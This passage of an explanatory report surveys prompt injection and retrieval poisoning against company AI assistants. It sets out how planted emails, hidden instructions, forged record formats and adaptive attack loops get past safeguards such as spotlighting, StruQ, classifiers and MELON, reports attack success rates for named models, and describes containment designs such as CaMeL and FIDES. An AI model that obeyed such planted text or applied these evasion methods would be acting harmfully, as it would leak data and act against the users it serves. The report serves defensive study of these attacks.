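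Conversations were also harder to attack. A system that rewrites each question using the conversation so far may search with words that the attacker did not anticipate. An employee might ask about a supplier's deliveries and then type "and when do we pay them?" The rewritten search could differ from every question in the planted emails.

Zou and colleagues saw a similar effect with an agent that could search repeatedly. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 72% of questions from NQ, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO, well below its results in a plain system. Those rates are still high for an attacker who has never seen the agent's searches. They also measure only false answers, which require the planted text to still influence the agent when it finishes. An instruction to send an email, by contrast, can cause harm as soon as the agent reads it.

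### What laboratory corpora leave out

Most of these experiments begin with the attacker's text already in the corpus. They therefore estimate *P*(*R* | *C*), often combined with the chance that the model believes the text, and provide little evidence about *P*(*C*). Some also skip the search. In *NeuroGenPoisoning*, Zhu, Fiondella and colleagues (2025) put each text directly into the model's prompt and report that between 88% and 95% of their final texts produced the attacker's answer.

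Standard question sets don't simulate a real inbox's spam filter, or staff who delete messages and report suspicious ones. They also lack per-user permissions, which would keep text planted in one person's mailbox out of a colleague's searches. If each employee's assistant searched only their own mail, an attacker would have to reach the right person as well as anticipate the question.

In the experiments, the attacker also tends to know the exact question in advance. Xu and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on attacks, and 33 of them assume a fixed target that the attacker knows. The other 31 aim at unknown future questions or try to recover unknown records, which is closer to what an outsider would face. Only two of 56 papers on defences deal with these broader attacks.

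Some omissions make attacks look harder than they are in practice. An outsider can send many emails on different topics over several months, and anyone who knows the business can guess that staff will ask about payment terms. Chang and colleagues also did not test reranking, in which a second model reads and reorders the best matches before the system passes any on. A reranker could make attacks harder by demoting an odd string of tokens, or easier by promoting a text that appears to answer the question perfectly.

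A company can measure part of this itself by taking real questions from its search logs, planting harmless texts on the same subjects in a copy of its corpus, and counting how often the planted texts reach the top five results. Unlike a figure from NQ, the result would apply to the company's own documents and search software.

### Controls before and during the search

The most direct control is to approve sources before indexing them. If the assistant answers questions about payment terms only from the folder of signed contracts, it can't retrieve the supplier's email. An insider could still plant false text in the folder, and so could an outsider who gets a false contract filed. Park and colleagues think trusted sources are often the strongest practical defence, but point out that such limits have the greatest drawbacks where information changes fast. The assistant would miss a genuine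 change of terms that the supplier had announced by email.

Provenance records let a company apply such rules to each chunk. The indexing program stores who wrote the text and when and how it arrived, so the search can exclude outside senders for certain questions. If staff discover a planted email, they can also use the records to find and delete everything else from the same sender, including notes the agent wrote after reading it, provided those notes carry the record too. But staff can't use the records to detect an attacker who writes from the supplier's real account.

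Evidence on how well these controls work is scarce. The survey by Xu and colleagues includes 42 papers on planting material, but only four whose main defence protects the document store or traces a bad answer back to it. Two of these defences keep provenance records, and one of those two uses cryptography to tie each answer to its evidence. The other two identify which stored passages caused a false answer.

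Researchers have done far more work on detecting suspicious text. Removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG, because the language model had worded each malicious text differently. A filter for near-duplicates might catch more, but it would have to avoid flagging the quoted replies and standard signatures common in real mailboxes.

Outlier detection relies on planted text looking unusual. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when the wording is hard for a language model to predict. Zou and colleagues found that perplexity couldn't separate their fluent texts from genuine ones. It did flag the odd strings that Chang and colleagues used, until they repeated the malicious text within the document, which lowered the document's perplexity below that of ordinary documents.

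Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on the original NQ corpus. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, stronger version | Instruction to refuse | AgentPoison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 62% | 88% | 85% | 99% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 83% | 88% | 48% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 85% | 100% |
| Filter for embeddings of unusual length | 61% | 89% | 85% | 100% |
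| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% | 2% |

TrustRAG did best by a wide margin. It groups retrieved passages by similarity to filter out weakly supported ones, and it changes how the system produces its answer. In the PoisonedRAG test it also raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%, but Zhang and colleagues call its protection partial after testing it on other collections. These tests also used existing attacks, and an attacker who knew about TrustRAG could write texts to get past it. Xu and colleagues found that few papers test their defences against such an attacker. Other designs have the model answer from each passage separately and then compare the answers.

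A company could also limit how many chunks the search returns from one source. With a limit of one, the 500-word email in the example would take one place instead of five, and the contract clause would be back in the model's input, in second place. The attacker would then need five sources to fill all five places. Anyone can open five free mailboxes, so the limit has to apply to something harder to obtain than an email address, such as an approved supplier account.

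An attacker may need only one place in the model's input. In a test by Chang and colleagues on the Natural Questions dataset, a single false document that repeated the question made an older model, Llama 2 7B, give the attacker's answer 58% of the time. Limiting the number of chunks per source does even less against a hidden instruction, which only has to appear once and doesn't have to outnumber the genuine text.

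## Can models and filters be trusted to ignore planted instructions?

Suppose the search returns the supplier's email, with its hidden line, among the top five chunks. The company then depends on the model to ignore the line and answer the question about payment terms. If the model follows the line, the attack has met its third condition (*A* in the earlier formula). Developers try to prevent this by marking retrieved text as data, training models to rank instructions by source, and screening text with classifiers.

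### Marking retrieved text

Spotlighting, described earlier, is Microsoft's method of marking outside text and telling the model not to obey it. Prompt sandwiching is simpler still. The program repeats the employee's question after the chunks, so the last request the model reads is genuine.

Both techniques change only the prompt, so a developer can add them to any model without retraining it, but nothing forces the model to comply.

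StruQ, short for "structured queries", combines markers with training. A program puts the instruction and the data into separate parts of a fixed format, using reserved markers. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an outsider can't fake the boundary. The developers train the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

A model trained with StruQ has only learned from examples to respect the boundary between instructions and data, so StruQ lacks the guarantee that parameterised queries give a database.

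### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy in which the operator's standing instructions come first, the user's request comes second, and instructions in retrieved text have no authority.

To teach a model to ignore planted instructions, developers give it conflicting requests, such as a request to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward it. They prepare two replies, one that summarises the email and one that follows the planted instruction, and adjust the model's weights to make the summary more likely. MetaSecAlign, a research model meant to protect agents, uses this kind of training.

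Google trains Gemini on attacks from its own testing. SecurityWeek reports that in an email test, this training reduced the success rate of Tree of Attacks with Pruning from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. This automated attack tries many wordings, drops the failures and develops the promising ones. Google DeepMind (2025) says the training did not significantly affect Gemini's ordinary work, but that no model is completely immune.

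It can be hard to tell what a model has learned from such training. A model may ignore an order to steal passwords because the order looks dangerous rather than because it came from an email. It might then obey an emailed order that looks harmless. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

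Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, suggests that refusing malicious requests and resisting prompt injection are at least partly separate abilities. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, yet it matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test Anthropic reports. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

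### Screening text with classifiers

An injection classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the assistant's. Its developers train it on ordinary text and known attacks to score how closely a new text resembles an attack. The program can use the classifier to score each chunk before the assistant reads it and remove any chunk that scores above a threshold. The program can also run a classifier on the assistant's answer before anyone sees it.

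A lower threshold catches more attacks but also removes more genuine text. Suppose ten of the company's 200,000 chunks contain planted instructions. A classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine chunks would flag about 1,000 genuine ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged chunks would be an attack, and if the program removed them all, employees would lose real mail and contracts.

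Other detectors test how a model behaves when it reads the text. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the employee's question with a request to summarise what the agent's tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the retrieved text probably prompted it, because the second run didn't include the employee's question. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under suspicion. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably overridden that instruction.

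### What adaptive attacks did to these safeguards

Most developers of these safeguards reported that almost no attacks got through. They usually tested against a fixed collection of attacks, often those in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks. Those attacks were written without knowledge of the safeguard being tested, but a real attacker can study a safeguard and change the attack until it works.

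Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who did adapt. The researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly deal with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model misbehave. The other ten include all the safeguards named above.

In each automated attack, a program repeatedly wrote texts, tested them against the defence, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. Depending on the defence, the researchers used a language model that rewrote the most promising texts, a model they trained by trial and error, or a mathematical search over individual tokens. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

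| Safeguard | Type | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Marking | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Marking and training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

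AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Data Sentinel also failed in every case, but it is not in the table because its test used a different measure.

The rows can't be used to rank the safeguards, because Nasr and colleagues used each developer's own test where they could. To beat StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a specific phrase, which is much easier than making an agent send a file.

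The percentages also don't give the chance that a single email will work. They are the share of test cases in which the attacker found a working text within the number of tries the researchers allowed. Against the classifiers, the attacking program could also see the classifier's score for each text. Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-resourced attacker to test whether each defence could fail, and they did not measure the resources needed to break it.

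The human attackers did even better, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a subset of cases that both groups tried, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in all of them.

The planted texts that succeeded often presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's request. A classifier can hardly flag such a text without also flagging many ordinary business emails. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more classifiers didn't solve the problem, though they still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

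Other researchers have found the same pattern, with lower rates. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past each of eight defences more than 50% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The best attack's average success rate across several defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacker could adapt. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had been among the strongest defences against fixed attacks. The paper gives two reasons: many defences judge each retrieved text separately instead of checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task, and training examples cover too few of the strategies that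 attackers use.

Some developers now publish adaptive tests of their own defences. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that cuts suspicious passages out of a retrieved document and passes the rest to the model. Its developers designed an attack with full knowledge of the filter, and it succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on a set of longer ones. These results are better than most in the study by Nasr and colleagues, but they come from a single attack designed by people with an interest in the filter doing well.

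### Results for current models

Developers of commercial models have had time to respond to such findings, and several now report how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. The tests use different tasks, attackers and safeguards, so a model with a lower rate in one test isn't necessarily safer than a model with a higher rate in another.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 provides the clearest comparison between companies, using a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.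 These figures don't separate runs with and without the companies' extra safeguards, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in publishing a comparison that favored its own models.

How an agent works can matter as much as which model it uses. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted programming environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

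Anthropic has reported much lower rates for agents that work in a web browser. In late 2025 it reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will face, this result would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier.

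Gray Swan also ran the public competition that produced the earlier rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported the results, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as from British and American government AI institutes, so the competition wasn't wholly independent of the companies. It also recorded whether attacks went unnoticed, which Gray Swan considers essential because users can't protect themselves from attacks they can't see.

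Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from that competition succeed against recent Gemini models. They doubted that the problem was solved, because the attackers had not written those texts for the newer models. So they built a stronger attacker and tested it on seven models, including Google's newest, Gemini 4 Argon.

Their test has 100 scenarios. In each one, an agent works on a user's request, such as booking a tutoring session, and the last piece of data it receives contains the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is the unrelated action the attacker asked for, with the right details, such as recording someone's blood pressure. The actions don't have to be harmful, so a model can't pass just by detecting harmful instructions.

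The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents, run with Gemini 4 Argon, that share notes and can see each other's best attempts. Each agent can test 20 texts per scenario, for a total of 320 attempts. The researchers turned off Google's safeguards outside the model. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

| Model under attack | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
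|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Argon resisted planted instructions far better than any other model in the test. The three models in the bottom rows have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They do well on ordinary tests of ability but barely resisted in this test. A company that runs an open model on its own computers for privacy may therefore be accepting a higher risk of injection.

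Success depended heavily on the attacker's ability. The older Gemini Flash models never beat Argon within 150 attempts, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which criminals could run themselves, succeeded in about 3% of scenarios. A model's measured resistance may therefore fall as better attacking models become available, even if the model doesn't change.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Google's external safeguards switched on. The open model GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six (7.5%) within 25 attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash was a much weaker target than Argon, but an attacker on the open internet would face those safeguards too.

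These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more models on 9 November. A company has to check which model its assistant uses now before relying on a published rate.

### A hundred attempts at 1%

A low rate per attempt can still produce a high chance of failure over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

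$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^n$$

At 1% per attempt, an attacker with 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are seldom independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction.

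Treating every attempt as an independent trial with the same chance of success gives too high a figure when some systems resist nearly everything and others are easy to fool. Suppose one assistant in 50 obeys half of all planted instructions and the other 49 never obey any. A test of all 50 would find a success rate of 1% per attempt, which implies that 100 attempts on each would compromise 63% of them. In fact, the attacker would have succeeded against only one assistant, or 2%. The company with that assistant is still almost certain to suffer a successful attack.

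The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The most likely explanation for the difference is that some test cases were much harder than others.

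The formula underestimates attackers' success when they learn from their failures. Argon's attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At that rate, they would have reached about 26% within 320 attempts, but they reached 34%.

Attackers can also use what they learn from one target against the next. In most of their tests, Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacking agents a fixed list of strategies. With that list, Argon beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios within 150 attempts. In another test, Argon started with an empty list and added a strategy whenever it found a new kind of attack that worked, and it succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

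A company can't find *n* by counting the suspicious emails in its own mailbox, because an attacker may have made 300 attempts on a private account first.

### Falling rates and persistent attackers

Supporters of layered safeguards can point to progress. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In the test by Kurakin and colleagues, the rate within 150 attempts was 97% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 13% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind says it aims to make attacks harder and more costly, and these results suggest it is succeeding.

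Such an improvement could determine whether retrieval is worth having for the company assistant. The invented figures in the first section included a 10% chance that the model would obey a planted instruction, which gave each malicious email a 2.25% chance of success overall. Three independent emails would therefore push the risk above the 6% a year that the company could accept. If the model obeyed only 0.2% of the time, as Opus 5 did in the single-attempt test, each email would have a 0.045% chance of success, and it would take 138 to exceed the limit. The 0.2% comes from a different setting, so it isn't an estimate of this company's risk, but it shows how much a more resistant model could help against attackers who send the same email to thousands of companies.

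Supporters of containment are concerned with a different attacker, one who wants a particular company's confidential prices and can make 320 attempts to get them. After that many attempts, even the most resistant model in Google's test failed in about a third of scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues expect attacks to improve along with models, and conclude that developers should add other defences around the model rather than rely on training alone. Their expectation fits David C's view that developers may never fix the flaw in the model itself.

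Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents similarly says a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises customers to limit which network addresses an agent can reach.

The containment argument is stronger for a company with valuable secrets, because testers chose the attackers' budget for the published rates and the company cannot limit a real attacker's budget. A company whose assistant reads only low-value material can reasonably give more weight to the falling rates.

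Even a well-contained agent needs a model that resists planted text. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) used five models, most of them small, to test attacks on an agent that writes medical reports, before and after a redesign that gave each part only the tools it needed. The redesign reduced the success rate of attacks from 31% to 10% for text planted in the reference collection and from 42% to 25% for text planted in patients' records. Attacks that tried to steal data or misuse tools almost never succeeded after the redesign. But 35 attacks still succeeded, and 32 of them changed the Covid-19 diagnosis in the report. Limits on tools could not prevent this, because writing the diagnosis was the agent's job.

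## Can the agent be built so that retrieved text cannot steer it?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted text, so some researchers assume that any model that reads the supplier's email will follow the instruction hidden in it. They design the agent so that the model that reads outside text can't send email, open links or choose the next step.

### One model plans and another reads

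In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes material between the models and carries out the actions.

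Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the reply as VAR2, and notifies the privileged model only that the summary is ready. When the privileged model requests that VAR2 be displayed, the controller puts the summary on the employee's screen without showing the privileged model the text of either the email or the summary.

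A hidden instruction in the email may steer the quarantined model towards sending out confidential figures, but that model has no means of sending anything. The controller never passes the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, though it may pass on a reply that ordinary code can check, such as one category from a fixed list. Willison also wanted strict limits on links and images in the displayed text, because they can be used to send data out, as EchoLeak later did.

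He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The pattern also has a gap that he hadn't noticed. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the payment schedule to the supplier's accounts contact, whose address is in their latest email. The privileged model plans the right steps, which include having the quarantined model extract the address. But a hidden line in the email can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the controller will then follow the unchanged plan and send the schedule there.

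*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes this weakness and presents CaMeL, a system designed to fix it.

### CaMeL's plan, tags and checks

CaMeL keeps the two models but replaces the simple controller with an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line and can apply extra rules as it goes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the process, which has four steps:

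1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, before anyone has retrieved any text.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a line requires someone to read untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which can be required to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
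4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to CaMeL, explains that each policy returns either "allow" or "deny".

For the question about payment terms, the privileged model might write this program:

```
chunks = search_documents("payment terms, supplier", top=5)
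answer = ask_quarantined_model("What are the terms?", chunks)
show_to_employee(answer)
```

The supplier's email is one of the five chunks, so the quarantined model reads the hidden instruction on the second line. The model can't look up the confidential figures or send a message. The program contains no line that does either, and the planted text can't add one. The model may well obey the instruction, which would meet the third condition for a successful attack, but nothing is stolen as long as the employee's screen doesn't load outside links or images.

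The request to send the payment schedule needs a longer program:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accounts address", email)
schedule = get_document("supplier payment schedule")
send_email(to=address, attachment=schedule)
```

Here the hidden line can still change the address, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an outside email. Suppose the company's email policy requires that an address taken from outside text match the supplier directory, and that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment. The attacker's address meets neither requirement, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee for approval.

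The second rule matters more if the intruder has broken into the supplier's real account. The intruder could then use the hidden line to request a reply to the supplier's usual address, which is in the directory. The assistant would still refuse to send confidential figures that the supplier is not allowed to read. But it would send the intruder the payment schedule, because the company cannot distinguish the intruder from the supplier's staff.

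Since the privileged model sees only the employee's request, the company could use a powerful hosted model for planning and a smaller model on its own computers for reading. The hosted model's provider would then never receive the contracts.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents. When one agent's output reaches another as a tool result, CaMeL treats any planted text in it as untrusted data that can't change the second agent's plan. The group that leaked SSH keys in Chang and colleagues' test had no such protection.

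### FIDES and its two labels

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces in code where data with each label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, another version developed by Microsoft researchers.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and its permitted readers are the people who could read both:

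$$\text{Readers}(x,y)=\text{Readers}(x)\cap\text{Readers}(y)$$

For example, if the employee and the legal department may read a contract, and the employee and the supplier may read an email, then only the employee may read a summary of both. The assistant can show the summary on the employee's screen but can't send it to the supplier or the legal department.

Two policies use these labels. Under the integrity policy, an agent may take a consequential action, such as paying an invoice, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Under the confidentiality policy, an agent may send data to a group of recipients only if all of them may read it:

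$$\text{Recipients}\subseteq\text{Readers}(\text{data})$$

The confidentiality policy on its own doesn't stop planted text from prompting a message, but it limits what the message can reveal.

In FIDES, the planning model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, as in an ordinary agent, instead of writing the whole program at the start. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides only the untrusted parts behind variable names. For instance, the planning model may see when an email arrived, but only a variable name in place of its body.

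Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden text. It can send a question to a quarantined model and require an answer in a fixed form. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to book any meeting that a supplier has requested, the quarantined model can answer yes or no when asked if the email requests one. Planted text can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry a new instruction, so the company can decide to let the assistant act on it.

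The labels track data but not everything someone could infer from the agent's choices. An attacker who can watch the order of the agent's tool calls may still learn something, as in the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any visible action once the agent had read confidential material.

### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six patterns that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

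| Pattern | What it permits | What it gives up | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions | The model never sees the results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The agent carries out steps it chose in advance | It can't change the steps after reading | Alter what a step contains, such as the body of an email |
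| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each document | Only checked results, such as yes or no, reach the final step | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A planner uses tools while another model reads | The planner can't see the text | Corrupt the values that the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | The program has to anticipate what the task needs | Alter the values that the program handles |
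| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model replies | The reply can't draw on the deleted text | Affect the reply if it is in the retrieved results instead of the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. One model examines each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can get that file included, but it can't make the agent open other files or change the recipient.

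For an email and calendar assistant, "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests planning before reading untrusted text, the dual LLM pattern or a CaMeL-style program. The paper doesn't claim that any pattern makes a general-purpose agent safe, and considers it unlikely that such an agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models.

### Task completion, attacks and speed

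Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 simulated user tasks, using GPT-4o. They paired these tasks with 36 malicious ones. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, because the planning model could still open hidden text.

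The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
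| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with similar checks. But a company that currently has no checks would see its agent go from completing 84% of tasks to completing 50%. The gap is smaller under attack, which reduced the unprotected agent's average to 72% while FIDES stayed at about 50%.

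Some of this loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are now old, so a current model might lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* likewise predicts that the loss from using CaMeL will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

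*The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style split on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using web pages that tried to make an agent reveal a secret. Reworded attacks succeeded in 21.2% of runs with no defence and 32.5% with SecAlign, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions. With the agent split in two, all 210 attacks failed because the model that read the page had no access to the secret. The split agent also produced a usable summary in nine of ten runs on harmless pages. That is a small sample, and according to the paper the test was favourable because the agent could plan its work without knowing what the page contained. CaMeL's developers reported much larger losses in usefulness on tasks where the content mattered.

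Adaptive attacks are harder to stop than fixed ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with a program that rewrites its attack text based only on whether each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, an injection classifier, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks got through. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective. Ma and colleagues found that defences built around the agent tended to withstand adaptive attacks better than filters or changes to the prompt, but most of the defences they tested were either insecure or made the agent much less useful.

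*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL also responds significantly more slowly than filters and defences that only change the prompt, partly because CaMeL's programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

### False content and forged records

Now suppose the supplier's email contains no instruction but falsely states that payment is due within seven days, when the contract allows 30. CaMeL runs the same three-line program. The quarantined model reads the email and reports seven days, and the interpreter shows this answer to the employee. Every step complies with the policy, because CaMeL controls where values go and doesn't check whether they are true.

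The other designs have the same limit. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant sends a user's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule the boss receives. Costa and colleagues point out that one malicious email could cause a summary of several emails to be empty. A stricter policy could forbid untrusted text in outgoing messages, but then the assistant couldn't forward a summary of anything an outsider had written.

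The tags do offer some help. They record that the answer drew on an outside email, so the software could warn the employee to check the contract.

Attackers can also forge the information that an agent uses to decide whom to trust. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that imitates the structure of a trusted record. For example, an attacker can add punctuation and field names to the body of an email so that a second email, from a different sender, appears to begin there. Ordinary software still parses this as one email, but a language model may interpret it as two, with the second coming from a colleague. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a model interprets the format by likelihood instead of by strict rules.

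In tests on six models, this trick worked 31% to 43% of the time with JSON, a common data format. Against leading defences for agents, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50%. Choi and colleagues also used the trick on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They made a stranger's comment appear to come from a project's maintainer, which led the agent to run malicious commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

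Labels can reduce this risk if ordinary code assigns them before a model reads anything. The mail server records who sent a message, and FIDES would hide the body, including the forged second email, from the planning model. The protection fails if the program instead relies on a quarantined model to identify who wrote the message.

### RobustRAG: a separate answer from each passage

RobustRAG deals directly with false content. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that when a program pastes all the retrieved passages into one prompt, a single planted passage can determine the answer. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers in a way that limits each passage's influence.

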